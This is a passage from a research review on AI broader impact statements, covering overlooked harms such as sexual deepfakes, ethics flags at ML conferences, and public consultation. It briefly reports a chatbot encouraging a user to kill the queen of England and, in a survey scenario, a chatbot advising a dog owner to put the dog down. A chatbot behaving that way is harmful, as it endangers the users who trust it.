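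The statement leaves out jobs, copyright, over-reliance on AI and mental health. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the impacts were "numerous" and that they were concentrating on two, but these were large omissions. Allaham and colleagues found economic risks, including job loss, in about 25% of news articles that reported negative impacts of AI, and cognitive risks, which include over-reliance and damage to mental health, in 14%. Many of these articles describe fears about the future, so the percentages don't measure how much harm had occurred.

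In one incident they cite, a chatbot called Sarai encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail to "kill the queen of England". The danger came from the conversation itself, not from bias or from a criminal using generated text to deceive somebody. Brown and colleagues had thought carefully about how people might use a language model against others, but much less about how it might affect its own users.

### Fake news and sexual deepfakes

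Manipulated images are a second case. In 2020, 18 of the 300 statements in the sample discussed effects on the media, mainly misinformation. One team warned that people could use its image editor for "ill-intended misinformation (fake news)". Another mentioned "harmful DeepFakes" without saying what the harm would be.

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) helped to establish the method behind Stable Diffusion and many other image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. The paper warned in its statement that people could produce fake images and videos of "high profile figures for political purposes", but it did not mention sexual images.

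The political fakes did appear, and so did sexual images. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a study of real cases, describes a fake Vladimir Putin declaring martial law and cites an advertisement for Ron DeSantis that used generated pictures of Donald Trump. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion, includes more than 65,000 images generated from prompts that named Trump. Female celebrities were also frequent subjects, and some prompts put them in a sexual context that the researchers thought could count as non-consensual pornography.

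Four years later, sexual deepfakes led to a change in European law. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) describes the ban as "direct fallout from the Grok scandal", in which X's AI tool Grok generated sexualised images. Lawmakers adopted it on 8 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that it covers both apps built for this purpose and other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. The ban shows that lawmakers took the harm seriously, though it doesn't measure how many people were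 hurt.

Researchers could have foreseen this in 2020. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, and the press covered the videos widely. Under the media-attention test that Hecht and colleagues proposed, anyone publishing a better image generator should have mentioned this harm. Some authors may have, since Nanayakkara and colleagues quote only a few of the statements about images. A quick search of the full collection for words such as "pornography" would show whether any did.

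The omission matters because the two harms need different remedies. The diffusion paper offered some reassurance by noting that generated images still had subtle flaws that let software detect them. Detection helps against fake news, because a voter who knows that a video is fake can disregard it. It helps much less when classmates pass around a fake nude picture of a girl, who may be humiliated even if everybody knows it is fake.

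This case also shows how much the score depends on how broadly a researcher defines a harm. The diffusion statement's prediction was correct if the harm is defined as "malicious fake images", but not if it is defined as "sexual images of real people". A sensible rule would be to count a prediction as correct only if it names the kind of victim and the kind of damage that occurred.

Authors who follow the current NeurIPS guidance could easily repeat the omission. *Diff-Aid* (2026), a paper on generating images from text, reprints that guidance with its checklist answers. The guidance still gives "Deepfakes for disinformation" as its example for image generators, and it lists only disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as malicious uses.

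### Lists of risks against recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues come closest to a systematic comparison. They examined two sets of anticipated risks alongside the 869 incidents. One was the MIT Risk Repository, which holds 967 risks from 43 frameworks, most of them by academics. The other came from model cards, the documents in which developers describe the AI models they share on the website Hugging Face. As with impact statements, the people who built the system write the model cards, usually without any outside check.

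Model cards have the same problem with boilerplate as impact statements. Of 461,181 cards, only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Most of the developers had left the website's template unfilled.

The table breaks down each source by type of risk. The researchers' figure in the first row is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Type of risk | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
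|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about faults they could see while testing, and very little about people who might misuse their models. One developer of a video generator listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues point out that realistic faces could lead to many different harms, and that the description gives nobody a way to prevent them. They conclude that researchers also overlook malicious use, but by a much smaller gap (17% against 22%).

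These figures cannot give precision or recall because Rao and colleagues compared the sizes of categories without matching individual predictions to events. Researchers could devote exactly 22% of their list to malicious use without describing any scam that took place. The comparison also does not account for dates, so some "anticipated" risks may come from papers written after the incidents. A long list of possible risks also does not forecast how often each will happen.

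*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the incident databases it draws on rarely capture harms that build up gradually, such as artists' work losing value or people losing the habit of critical thinking, because they define an incident as a single event. Rao and colleagues defend researchers' interest in such harms as "forward-looking". They may be right, but these harms would also make up a low share of recorded incidents if researchers had exaggerated the danger.

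Harms are also difficult to count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, so an entry does not prove that anyone was hurt. A similar monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, groups news articles in four-day windows, so it may record the same incident again when journalists return to a story months later, as they often do. A researcher using either source to score impact statements would need to check each entry.

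### What the news covers

News coverage is broader than an incident database because it includes slow changes and public worries. Allaham and colleagues collected 42,853 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 of them.

Comparing their results with the 2020 statements suggests where authors and journalists differ. Labour came up in 6% of the sampled statements, while economic risks came up in 25% of the articles. Authors were more likely than journalists to raise bias (24% against 13%), privacy (19% against 14%) and the environment (10% against 2%), though some mentioned the environment to say that their method would save energy. The comparison is loose because the categories don't match exactly and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed what people worried about.

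The news is not a neutral record of harm either. Right-leaning outlets mentioned environmental risks in 0.7% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 2.4%, though both were covering the same technology. About 7% of all the articles discussed threats to humanity's existence, which had not come about. In a check of 1,060 impacts, the language model had also put about 15% in a clearly wrong category.

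News is more useful for finding harms that experts have left out. Allaham and colleagues started with a list of risks from government and company policies, and had to add 16 categories to cover what journalists reported. These included over-reliance and emotional harm, neither of which appears in the GPT-3 statement.

In *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), the same three researchers explored whether language models trained on news could suggest impacts to authors. They tried the idea by giving their own paper's abstract to several models. Mistral-7B's output included a danger they had not considered, that such a tool might invent impacts with no basis in reality. Adding such suggestions to a statement cannot lower its recall, because it still contains every harm the authors had already named. It would lower precision if most of the additions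 never happened.

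## Does naming an ethical problem change the research?

Naming an ethical problem seems to change how researchers describe their work more often than it changes the work itself. The best evidence comes from reviewers' ethics flags rather than broader impact statements, because anyone can compare a paper before and after it is flagged. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 flagged papers resubmitted after a rejection or withdrawal. Researchers had changed their methods or procedures in response to the concern in only 17% of them.

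### What can follow an ethics flag

Suppose a reviewer flags a paper on recognising people by their walk, because the researchers filmed passers-by without asking. The researchers might delete the footage and film volunteers, or just add a paragraph about privacy. The conference could accept the paper if they make certain changes, or reject it. After a rejection, they could revise the paper, send the same version elsewhere or give up the project.

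Some security conferences have published controversial papers with a warning on the first page. Hantke and colleagues found that their interviewees had mixed views on this. One pointed out that copies on public servers often lack the warning. Another had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another leading conference accept it.

The table shows what organisers have reported about ethics review at four AI conferences.

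| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers given ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 with strong technical reviews | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 250 | 8 | 1 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | At least 20 in detail | 5 | None reported |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |

The 2020 figures come from the NeurIPS organisers' report, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). The conference's communications chair told VentureBeat that flagged papers needed the ethics reviewers' approval that year. NeurIPS sent the ethics reviewers only papers that had impressed the technical reviewers, so almost every ethics review could decide whether a paper was accepted.

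In 2021, NeurIPS sent its ethics reviewers nearly every flagged paper, including many that would fail on technical grounds anyway. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". All eight conditionally accepted papers eventually got in. NeurIPS rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due.

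Authors can sometimes meet a condition without changing their research. In 2020 some had to remove problematic datasets, but others only had to rewrite their broader impact section. At the 2021 conference of the ACL's North American chapter (NAACL), most conditions were requests for clarification, for example about ethics board approval or a website's terms of service, according to the conference's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*.

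ICLR divided its 190 flagged papers between its program chairs and its ethics committee. When a reviewer worried about bias in a model, the paper went to the committee only if the model was being deployed or could do immediate harm. The program chairs therefore handled many of the more distant harms that a broader impact statement is supposed to cover.

The 2025 ACL conference was stricter. It rejected or set conditions on 30% of the papers that received ethics review, according to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*. These records are not always reliable. For the 2021 North American conference, the same table lists 15 conditional acceptances and four rejections on ethical grounds, but the program chairs reported seven conditional acceptances, one of which ended in rejection.

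### Following flagged papers to their next version

Organisers' reports cover papers only up to the conference's decision. Nishi and colleagues could go further because ICLR publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and searched 185,194 reviews for ethics flags. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 papers. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026. Of all the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

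Because authors often change a paper's title or co-authors before resubmitting it, Nishi and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an index of academic papers, for variants of each title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601 likely matches, read each pair, and kept the 446 they judged to describe the same project.

For each one, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted data, models, evaluations and experimental design as methods, and matters such as consent, oversight and access to data as procedures.

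| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 76 papers, authors changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing details that identified people, introducing consent, adding safety tests or restricting access to data.

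Nishi and colleagues wanted to know whether flags change research, so they did not count the 153 papers with new wording as successes. Flags look more useful for informing readers, since authors changed something relevant in 229 papers (51%).

The four researchers who coded the papers met regularly to keep their judgements consistent, but they did not report how often they agreed. Some cases must have been hard to classify. For example, a team that promises to share its data only with approved researchers has changed a procedure, rather than just the paper's wording, only if it keeps that promise.

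### Concessions that disappeared

Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers, because comparing two versions of a paper cannot show why its authors changed it. They chose 11 papers in which the research seemed to have changed, six in which the relevant practice was already in place, and eight with no apparent change.

While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it. Some of these concessions were missing from the next version. Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors dropped them because the original reviewers no longer had power over the paper. This is plausible, but the study does not report how many concessions disappeared, and a team rewriting a paper for a new audience may cut a promised passage along with other material.

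Authors also had stronger reasons to address other criticisms. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, that reviewer gave the paper a 6 and the others gave it a 4 or 5, so the authors had more to gain by satisfying the lower-scoring reviewers.

Three of the 25 researchers invited to an interview accepted. One described resubmissions as "mostly similar", with additions such as another table or "more metrics". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip".

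The third researcher accepted several of the reviewers' concerns as "fair points" but called peer review "really about an editorial process". The team cut the part that reviewers had focused on and rewrote the introduction for computer scientists. It also recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, a substantial change, but nothing in the interview links this to the ethics flag. Three volunteers cannot represent the researchers behind hundreds of papers, but their accounts fit the pattern in the larger sample.

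### Is 17% too low or too high?

The figure may be too low because it leaves out projects that authors abandoned. Nishi and colleagues found no resubmission for 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. Their search probably missed some resubmissions, and authors whose papers ICLR rejected in 2026 had less than a year to resubmit. But if the flag led authors to abandon even one in ten of the 1,411 projects, that would be 141, almost twice the 76 in which they changed methods or procedures. The study also leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes to get accepted.

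Some flags were also mistaken, so the papers' authors had nothing to fix. In 2021, NeurIPS assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper. Where both submitted a review, they agreed about 35% of the time that the paper had no ethical issue. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers found no apparent issue in at least 103 of 419 flagged main-track papers the following year. If 35% of the 446 ICLR flags were mistaken and none of those led to a change, authors changed methods or procedures in about 26% of the papers with a real problem.

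The figure could instead be too high, because there was no comparison group of unflagged papers. Researchers often add experiments after a rejection, and some would have added a safety test without a flag. If 10% of similar unflagged papers gained such a test or a consent procedure, the flags would explain only about seven of the 17 percentage points.

Many flags also concern how researchers treated people or data during a project, rather than how their work might affect society. At the 2025 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, reviewers and area chairs flagged 45 papers, according to FAccT (2025). The most common reason was that a study involving people did not mention review by an ethics committee. In the main track of NeurIPS 2023, reviewers flagged 76 of 395 papers, or 19%, for inappropriate applications and impact, based on the counts in NeurIPS (2023). They flagged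 more papers for bias (122) and privacy (91).

Authors can often deal with a missing consent form or an identifiable name, but a danger that comes from the purpose of the work is much harder to remove. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* include a sample review of a system that could reveal, rightly or wrongly, that someone is gay or transgender. The sample reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and suggests that the most the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. Nishi and colleagues did not report results by type of concern, so the rate of change for wider societal harms could be well below 17%.

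### Do the results apply to statements?

An ethics flag comes from someone other than the authors and can affect whether a conference accepts the paper. Authors write their own impact statements, usually without that pressure. If they seldom change their research after a flag, they probably change it even less often after writing a statement.

Researchers' responses to pressure from reviewers support this argument. All eight papers that NeurIPS conditionally accepted in 2021 were eventually published, whereas researchers whose papers ICLR rejected no longer had to satisfy the same reviewers and mostly left their methods unchanged. The two groups faced different demands, so the contrast is only suggestive. But an author who writes "this system could be used for surveillance" and gets no response has less reason to act than either group.

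On the other hand, authors may take a danger more seriously when they notice it themselves, because nobody has to persuade them of it. Several authors in the 25 review histories treated the ethical criticism as a dispute about the conventions of their discipline.

Authors can also reflect before they finish a project, whereas reviewers can flag a problem only after submission. A team that expects to write about surveillance might plan to film volunteers instead of passers-by. Reviewers would then have less to flag, and comparing two versions of the paper would not reveal the decision.

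Such early changes are probably uncommon, since none of the researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues had proactively considered unintended consequences. A statement seems more likely to influence its author's next project. One security researcher told Hantke and colleagues that the thinking done for a compulsory ethics section had become a baseline for later papers.

The ICLR results are therefore fairly good evidence that a statement written just before the deadline will rarely change the methods in the same paper. They provide little evidence about later projects. Research groups could test that by drafting statements at the start of randomly chosen projects and recording whether the plans for those projects changed more often than the plans for the others.

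### Carrying flags to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would confidentially state the type of concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern. Ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not learn about the earlier review, and the new conference would not have to follow it.

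In an experiment, NeurIPS 2021 sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. This suggests that if authors resubmitted flagged papers unchanged, new reviewers would fail to flag about six in seven of them. Some of the first flags will have been mistaken, but authors can also escape a justified one by resubmitting.

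Confidentiality matters because knowing about a previous rejection can prejudice reviewers. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) asked 133 inexperienced reviewers to assess 19 machine learning papers, and told a random half that the paper was a resubmission. Those reviewers scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the others did. Under the proposal, ordinary reviewers might still guess that a paper had been rejected before if an ethics reviewer joined the discussion. Conferences could make that harder to guess by handling a disclosed flag exactly like a new one.

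Mistaken flags would also follow authors to the next venue. Carrying over only concerns that an ethics reviewer has confirmed could prevent this, but in 2023 ICLR gave priority in ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. Flags were therefore least likely to be checked on the papers most likely to be rejected and submitted elsewhere.

Checking every flagged paper would take many more people. ICML's ethics reviewers could have covered 280 papers in 2026 if each had taken five, while reviewers at another conference, ICLR, flagged 1,100 that year.

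Authors would also have an incentive not to disclose earlier flags, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to work. Stelmakh and colleagues report that ICFP, a programming conference, stopped letting authors upload earlier reviews because nobody had done so the previous year. Other conferences could look up flags from ICLR, which publishes rejected papers under their authors' names, but NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only with the authors' permission.

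The rule could even make broader impact statements worse. If a flag followed a paper to its next conference, authors who fear being flagged would have more reason to write a bland statement.

ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for language research, already does something similar for reviews in general. Authors submit to a common pool and then take their completed reviews to a conference. Under its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, a resubmitted paper links to its earlier version and should return to the same reviewers unless the authors ask for new ones. A reviewer who raised a concern can then check whether the authors did what they promised. The ACL could compare how often authors drop concessions under this system and at ICLR. ACL Rolling Review's reviews are not public, so outside researchers would need the ACL's help.

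Requiring disclosure is worth trying for serious concerns that an ethics reviewer has confirmed, where the extra work would be justified and least likely to burden authors unfairly. It would make these concerns harder to ignore, but authors might still respond by adding a paragraph instead of changing the research.

Nishi and colleagues also propose a compulsory ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their data collection and experiments. Such a submission, or a review at the funding stage, would have a better chance of changing the research. The submission would probably have to be compulsory to reach the authors who most need it. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that had answered ethical questions about computer security papers. It closed because few people used it, and because the authors who most needed advice often hadn't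 realised that their work raised an ethical question.

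## Does involving affected people surface different or likelier harms?

People outside research raise harms that experts leave out, and they often describe them in more detail. We don't know whether those harms are more likely to happen, because in the studies below, researchers recorded what lay people expect from AI but didn't check later whether they were right.

### Informing, consulting and sharing decisions

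Authors can tell the public about their research, ask for people's views but decide alone, or give people a say in whether and how the work goes ahead. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) cites Arnstein's older "Ladder of Citizen Participation", which ranks such arrangements by how much power they give citizens.

Suppose a team is writing a paper on software that flags suspicious benefit claims. If the team publishes a plain summary, claimants can find out that the software exists, but the statement improves only if somebody writes in. In interviews, claimants could explain that casual workers earn a different amount every week, which the software might mistake for fraud. They might mention people the team had forgotten, such as a woman who files claims for her disabled father from her own computer. They might also rank the harms differently. The team may worry most about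 false accusations, while claimants dread three weeks without money for food during a check.

Sharing the decision with claimants would make it more legitimate. If claimants could insist that the team test the software on people with irregular incomes before releasing it, readers would have more reason to accept the team's view of which risks are tolerable than if claimants had only answered questions, which doesn't imply that they agreed to anything.

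In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish long-term partnerships, which they call "participation as justice", from short-term consultation. They also count unpaid work for machine learning as participation, for example when people classify photos to pass a website's security check. This work gives people no chance to object, so millions can take part in machine learning without contributing to an impact statement.

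### What lay people expect

In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger asked people in the European Union to write a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, in which generative AI damages the news. They analysed 119 stories by 35 news consumers, 41 content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and 43 IT workers.

News consumers, technology workers and content creators all wrote about job losses, fake news and polarisation. News consumers wrote more than the others about well-being, including addiction and depression. Technology workers were the main group to raise hacking, and content creators gave the fullest account of how journalism might get worse. In one of their stories, a journalist called Alejandro must choose between using an unreliable AI tool and doing the research himself, which is slower.

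Alejandro's dilemma is useful because he means no harm. In some of the stories, villains caused the damage, but in others it came from carelessness or commercial pressure. Kieslich and colleagues found that earlier expert frameworks contained less about the finances and moral trade-offs of people working in the industry.

About 89% of the writers were white and 71% had a degree, so they were not representative of the public. The study therefore cannot show what people with less education or influence would have added.

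Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 Americans for *Particip-AI*, recruiting roughly equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age groups. Participants read about a system like today's generative AI and a more powerful one five to ten years away. They listed tasks for both, chose the task that would change most, and described what could happen if someone misused the technology or it worked badly. They also said who would suffer most and rated the size of the impact on an eight-point scale.

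When asked about misuse, 35% of participants described social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, and 33% described economic harm. Only 17% described physical harm, but they gave it a higher average rating than economic harm received (6.7 against 5.4). Ranking harms by severity would therefore give a different order from ranking them by how many people mentioned them. However, small numbers of responses can distort the averages. The highest, 7.5, was for harms that slow human progress, which only about six people mentioned.

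Mun and colleagues compared participants' answers with a list of harms that experts had written. Participants named distrust of institutions, distrust of AI and stalled progress, which were not on the experts' list. One participant, for example, feared that patients would lose trust in medical professionals. The experts said more about environmental harm and the work of preparing data.

None of the stories about the news mentioned environmental costs either, though the task gave writers little reason to think of them. In 2020, some NeurIPS authors had mentioned the environment. Authors who replaced their own lists with the public's might therefore leave out some harms, so combining the two lists would be safer.

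Mun and colleagues also asked what people would lose if nobody developed the technology. One participant said immigrants would find it harder to get help with translation. Participants' ratings of these losses predicted their support for developing the technology better than their ratings of its harms did. A team that asks only about harms could therefore misjudge what people want it to do.

Collecting a range of views doesn't require hundreds of people. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) studied what online workers wrote about the possible negative impacts of 745 algorithms used by American governments. On average, each additional worker, up to five per algorithm, raised new topics, but the gains began to level off. Five workers could still miss harms, because people recruited from the same website may share the same blind spots, and someone who had been affected by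 the algorithm might have named a harm none of them knew about. The researchers' quality filter also rejected about a third of the explanations collected.

### Different harms are not necessarily likelier

Kieslich and colleagues asked for scenarios that were creative, specific, believable and plausible, and offered a £2 bonus for the best 10%. They were not trying to predict the future. In one story, criminals linked to former journalists and news presenters hack a radio station. That story is easier to picture than "security risks", but much less likely.

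Agreement between groups is also weak evidence that a harm is likely. All three groups may have written about fake news because they had read the same articles about it. Participants in the Particip-AI survey raised over-reliance and mental harm, which the GPT-3 team left out of its long 2020 statement, but they answered after the release of ChatGPT, when these dangers were much easier to see.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 960 Americans, comes closest to testing how well laypeople foresee harms. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios, most based on reported incidents. In one, a dog owner asks a chatbot about the dog's diarrhoea, and the chatbot recommends putting the dog down and lists clinics that will do it. Some participants read only the first part of a scenario and had to say what might go wrong.

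Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of problems that began earlier, such as how developers collect and use data. Researchers know where their own data came from, so researchers and participants could each identify problems the other group misses. But the survey measured awareness, and a participant who predicted a different failure from the one in the scenario may have been just as right. The sample was also unusually experienced, since 93% had used a generative AI tool.

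A better test would take a set of applied papers and have three groups each list the five harms they thought most likely: the papers' authors, lay people, and people already living with similar systems. After five years, judges who did not know who had written each list would check which harms had occurred. Comparing the last two groups would show whether direct experience improves predictions or whether lay people without it predict just as well.

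### Waiting for a Canadian visa

A Canadian case shows what people with direct experience can add. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to sort visitor visa applications. It published an algorithmic impact assessment of the system, along with a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' posts on Reddit.

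Only nine of the assessment form's 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer. The table shows what applicants could learn from the two documents.

| Subject | What IRCC and the reviewers disclosed | What they left out or barely explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The software sorts applications by complexity | What makes an application complex, and how sorting affects the wait |
| Decisions | The software can find an applicant eligible, but only officers refuse applications | Which details of an application the software uses |
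| Fairness | IRCC has a process for testing bias and considers gender | Many of the supporting documents, and much about nationality or wealth |
| Technical design | The model is a decision tree, a series of branching rules | The rules themselves |

IRCC had consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the privacy commissioner's office. Das and colleagues do not mention any consultation with applicants.

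Applicants on Reddit tried to work out the rules themselves. One asked why an officer had found a friend's C$1,500 insufficient for a four-hour stopover. Others wondered whether their nationality or an earlier American visa would affect their case. Applicants also compared waiting times, and one reported that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

IRCC had rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", and its overall impact as moderate and reversible. The posts show why applicants might disagree. One applicant had a job offer that would not stay open. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but an earlier application for them had failed. Even if a refusal were later reversed, her parents could still miss the birth.

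The posts are good evidence that delays and refusals hurt people, but they don't show that the software caused those delays and refusals. Officers make the refusals, and the software may have shortened the average wait. Das and colleagues argue that it mainly speeds up simple applications and does little for complicated ones. Their argument follows from how the system works, but they had no waiting times for either type of application. Reddit users may also differ from other applicants, and only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 posts belonged to the groups of discussions specifically about visitor visas.

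Even so, the posts would help someone writing a paper on a new way to sort visa applications. The author could write that people whose cases the software marks as complex may wait longer and miss a birth or lose a job, which is more specific than "errors could inconvenience applicants". A researcher could check part of this by comparing waiting times. The author would also have some evidence that the harm is realistic, because people already suffer from long waits. Researchers writing applied papers can often find such people, since new systems usually replace or resemble old ones.

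### The right to challenge an assessment

Applicants who disagree with an assessment still need a way to get it changed. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, add the public as a third party to the relationship between the actor who gives an account and the forum that can demand changes. They argue that a regulator relying on developers for information will drift towards the developers' priorities unless the public can challenge it, usually in court.

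People need standing, the legal right to have a court hear their case. American federal courts normally require a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. Many algorithmic harms don't meet this requirement because they are uncertain, spread across many people or hard to trace. Black video creators sued YouTube for restricting who could watch their videos and preventing them from earning money, and the court rejected their claims. *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, the published version of Metcalf, Moss and colleagues' argument, says cases like this are difficult partly because companies disclose so little about how they moderate content.

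Environmental law avoids some of these obstacles by letting people affected by a project sue the government agency that accepted a poor assessment, which is easier than suing the developer. Metcalf and colleagues describe how campaigners used this right to complain that assessments ignored the burden on disadvantaged communities that already lived with pollution. Their lawsuits and public pressure led to a presidential order requiring agencies to consider this burden. In this case, public action brought a different harm into assessments, one that people were already suffering.

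Someone harmed by a technology has no comparable right at an AI conference. Outsiders can comment publicly on ICLR submissions, but they have no formal say in the decision, and the comments come before most harms could occur. A conference could accept complaints about published statements, ask ethics reviewers to judge them, and attach a correction to the paper if the complaint was justified. This would be far cheaper than a lawsuit and would let people report harms that had already happened. Few affected people read machine learning papers, so charities and journalists would probably have to file most complaints.

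### Token consultation and its cost

Requiring authors to consult affected people could easily produce another formality. Sloane and colleagues describe how, when cities require workshops before approving a building project, the experts can hold the workshop and ignore what residents tell them. They call the wider problem "participation-washing". Conference authors already copy stock sentences about harm, and they could just as easily copy "we consulted relevant stakeholders".

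Authors might also consult the wrong people. Two interviewees in *Going public* (2023), an interview study at commercial AI labs, said that companies often bring in subject experts instead of lay people. Experts are easier to find and already know the vocabulary, but they may never have waited for a visa or had a benefit payment stopped.

Consultation can be extractive too, if researchers take people's time and knowledge and give nothing back. Sloane and colleagues want people to be able to refuse to contribute their labour, and to be paid if they agree. Even reading public posts raises this problem, because applicants who wrote about a refused visa did not do so to contribute to research.

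At the rate Mun and colleagues paid, a typical participant earned about $4, so their whole survey cost roughly $1,200 in fees. Similar surveys for all 24,661 papers submitted to ICML in 2026 would have cost about $30 million and needed 7.3 million responses. Asking five people about each paper would have cost about $500,000. Small surveys are therefore affordable, at least before counting researchers' time, but the lasting partnerships that give people real influence are not. Sloane and colleagues say that even consultation is "often prohibitively costly".

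Some papers have no obvious affected community to consult, so no amount of funding would help. For example, a paper might prove that one training method reaches its answer in fewer steps than another. Its authors could interview a thousand people without finding anyone with any experience of the theorem.

### Consulting by research area

A conference could address these objections by setting up a consultation panel for each research area, such as face recognition or medical imaging. Authors would then draw on the panel's findings. For $20,000 a year, a panel could pay 20 people $25 an hour for 40 hours each. Fifty panels would cost $1 million, or about $40 for each ICML submission. Panel members could also stay for several years and learn enough about the research to question it.

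The drawback is that a panel's findings would apply to hundreds of papers, so authors could paste them into every statement. Sloane and colleagues warn against one-size-fits-all consultation because settings differ. People who know how hospitals use medical scans may have little to say about a tool for rural clinics without a specialist. So authors would have to explain which of the panel's concerns applied to their method and why.

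Another option is to require consultation only for applied work, such as software for sorting visa applications. This would focus the effort on papers whose authors can identify the people affected. But it would also give authors a reason to present their work as general, and exempt some research with obvious victims. The 2020 paper on diffusion models, for example, presented a general method for generating images. Women who had already appeared in pornographic deepfakes could have told its authors about that harm, which the paper left out.

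A better rule would apply only when similar technology has already hurt people whom the researchers could identify. In those cases, researchers writing applied papers should speak to some of those people, and researchers developing general methods should at least use what a panel has learned. The rule would cover visa software and image generators but exempt the proof about training methods, whose authors could reasonably write that they had consulted nobody.

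## What does a statement add when it is used with other ethics tools?

A statement adds a public record of what the authors thought might go wrong and what they did about it. Other ethics tools can improve the thinking behind that record because researchers can use them earlier in a project and with more help. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested using statements as one tool among several, and the table lists four others that could accompany them. Researchers have mostly tested these tools separately, so the case for combining them with statements rests more on argument than on evidence.

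| Tool | When researchers use it | Who takes part | What it produces | Weakness of statements it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review tied to funding | Before the grant money arrives | Applicants and a panel from several disciplines | Commitments about the research design | Authors write too late to change the work |
| Impact assessment template | During a project, ideally more than once | The research team | Written answers about uses, harms and remedies | Authors start from a blank page |
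| Citing critical research | While writing about related work | Authors, who draw on other scholars | References to studies of known harms | Authors rely on their own impressions |
| Harm-suggesting software | During design or writing | A researcher using a language model or a collection of news reports | A list of possible harms | Authors overlook harms outside their experience |

### Ethics review as a condition of funding

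Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *ESR*. All applicants to a large AI grant programme at the university write a statement of at least a page. In the first part, they describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they explain how researchers in their field should reduce those risks and how their own design does so. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

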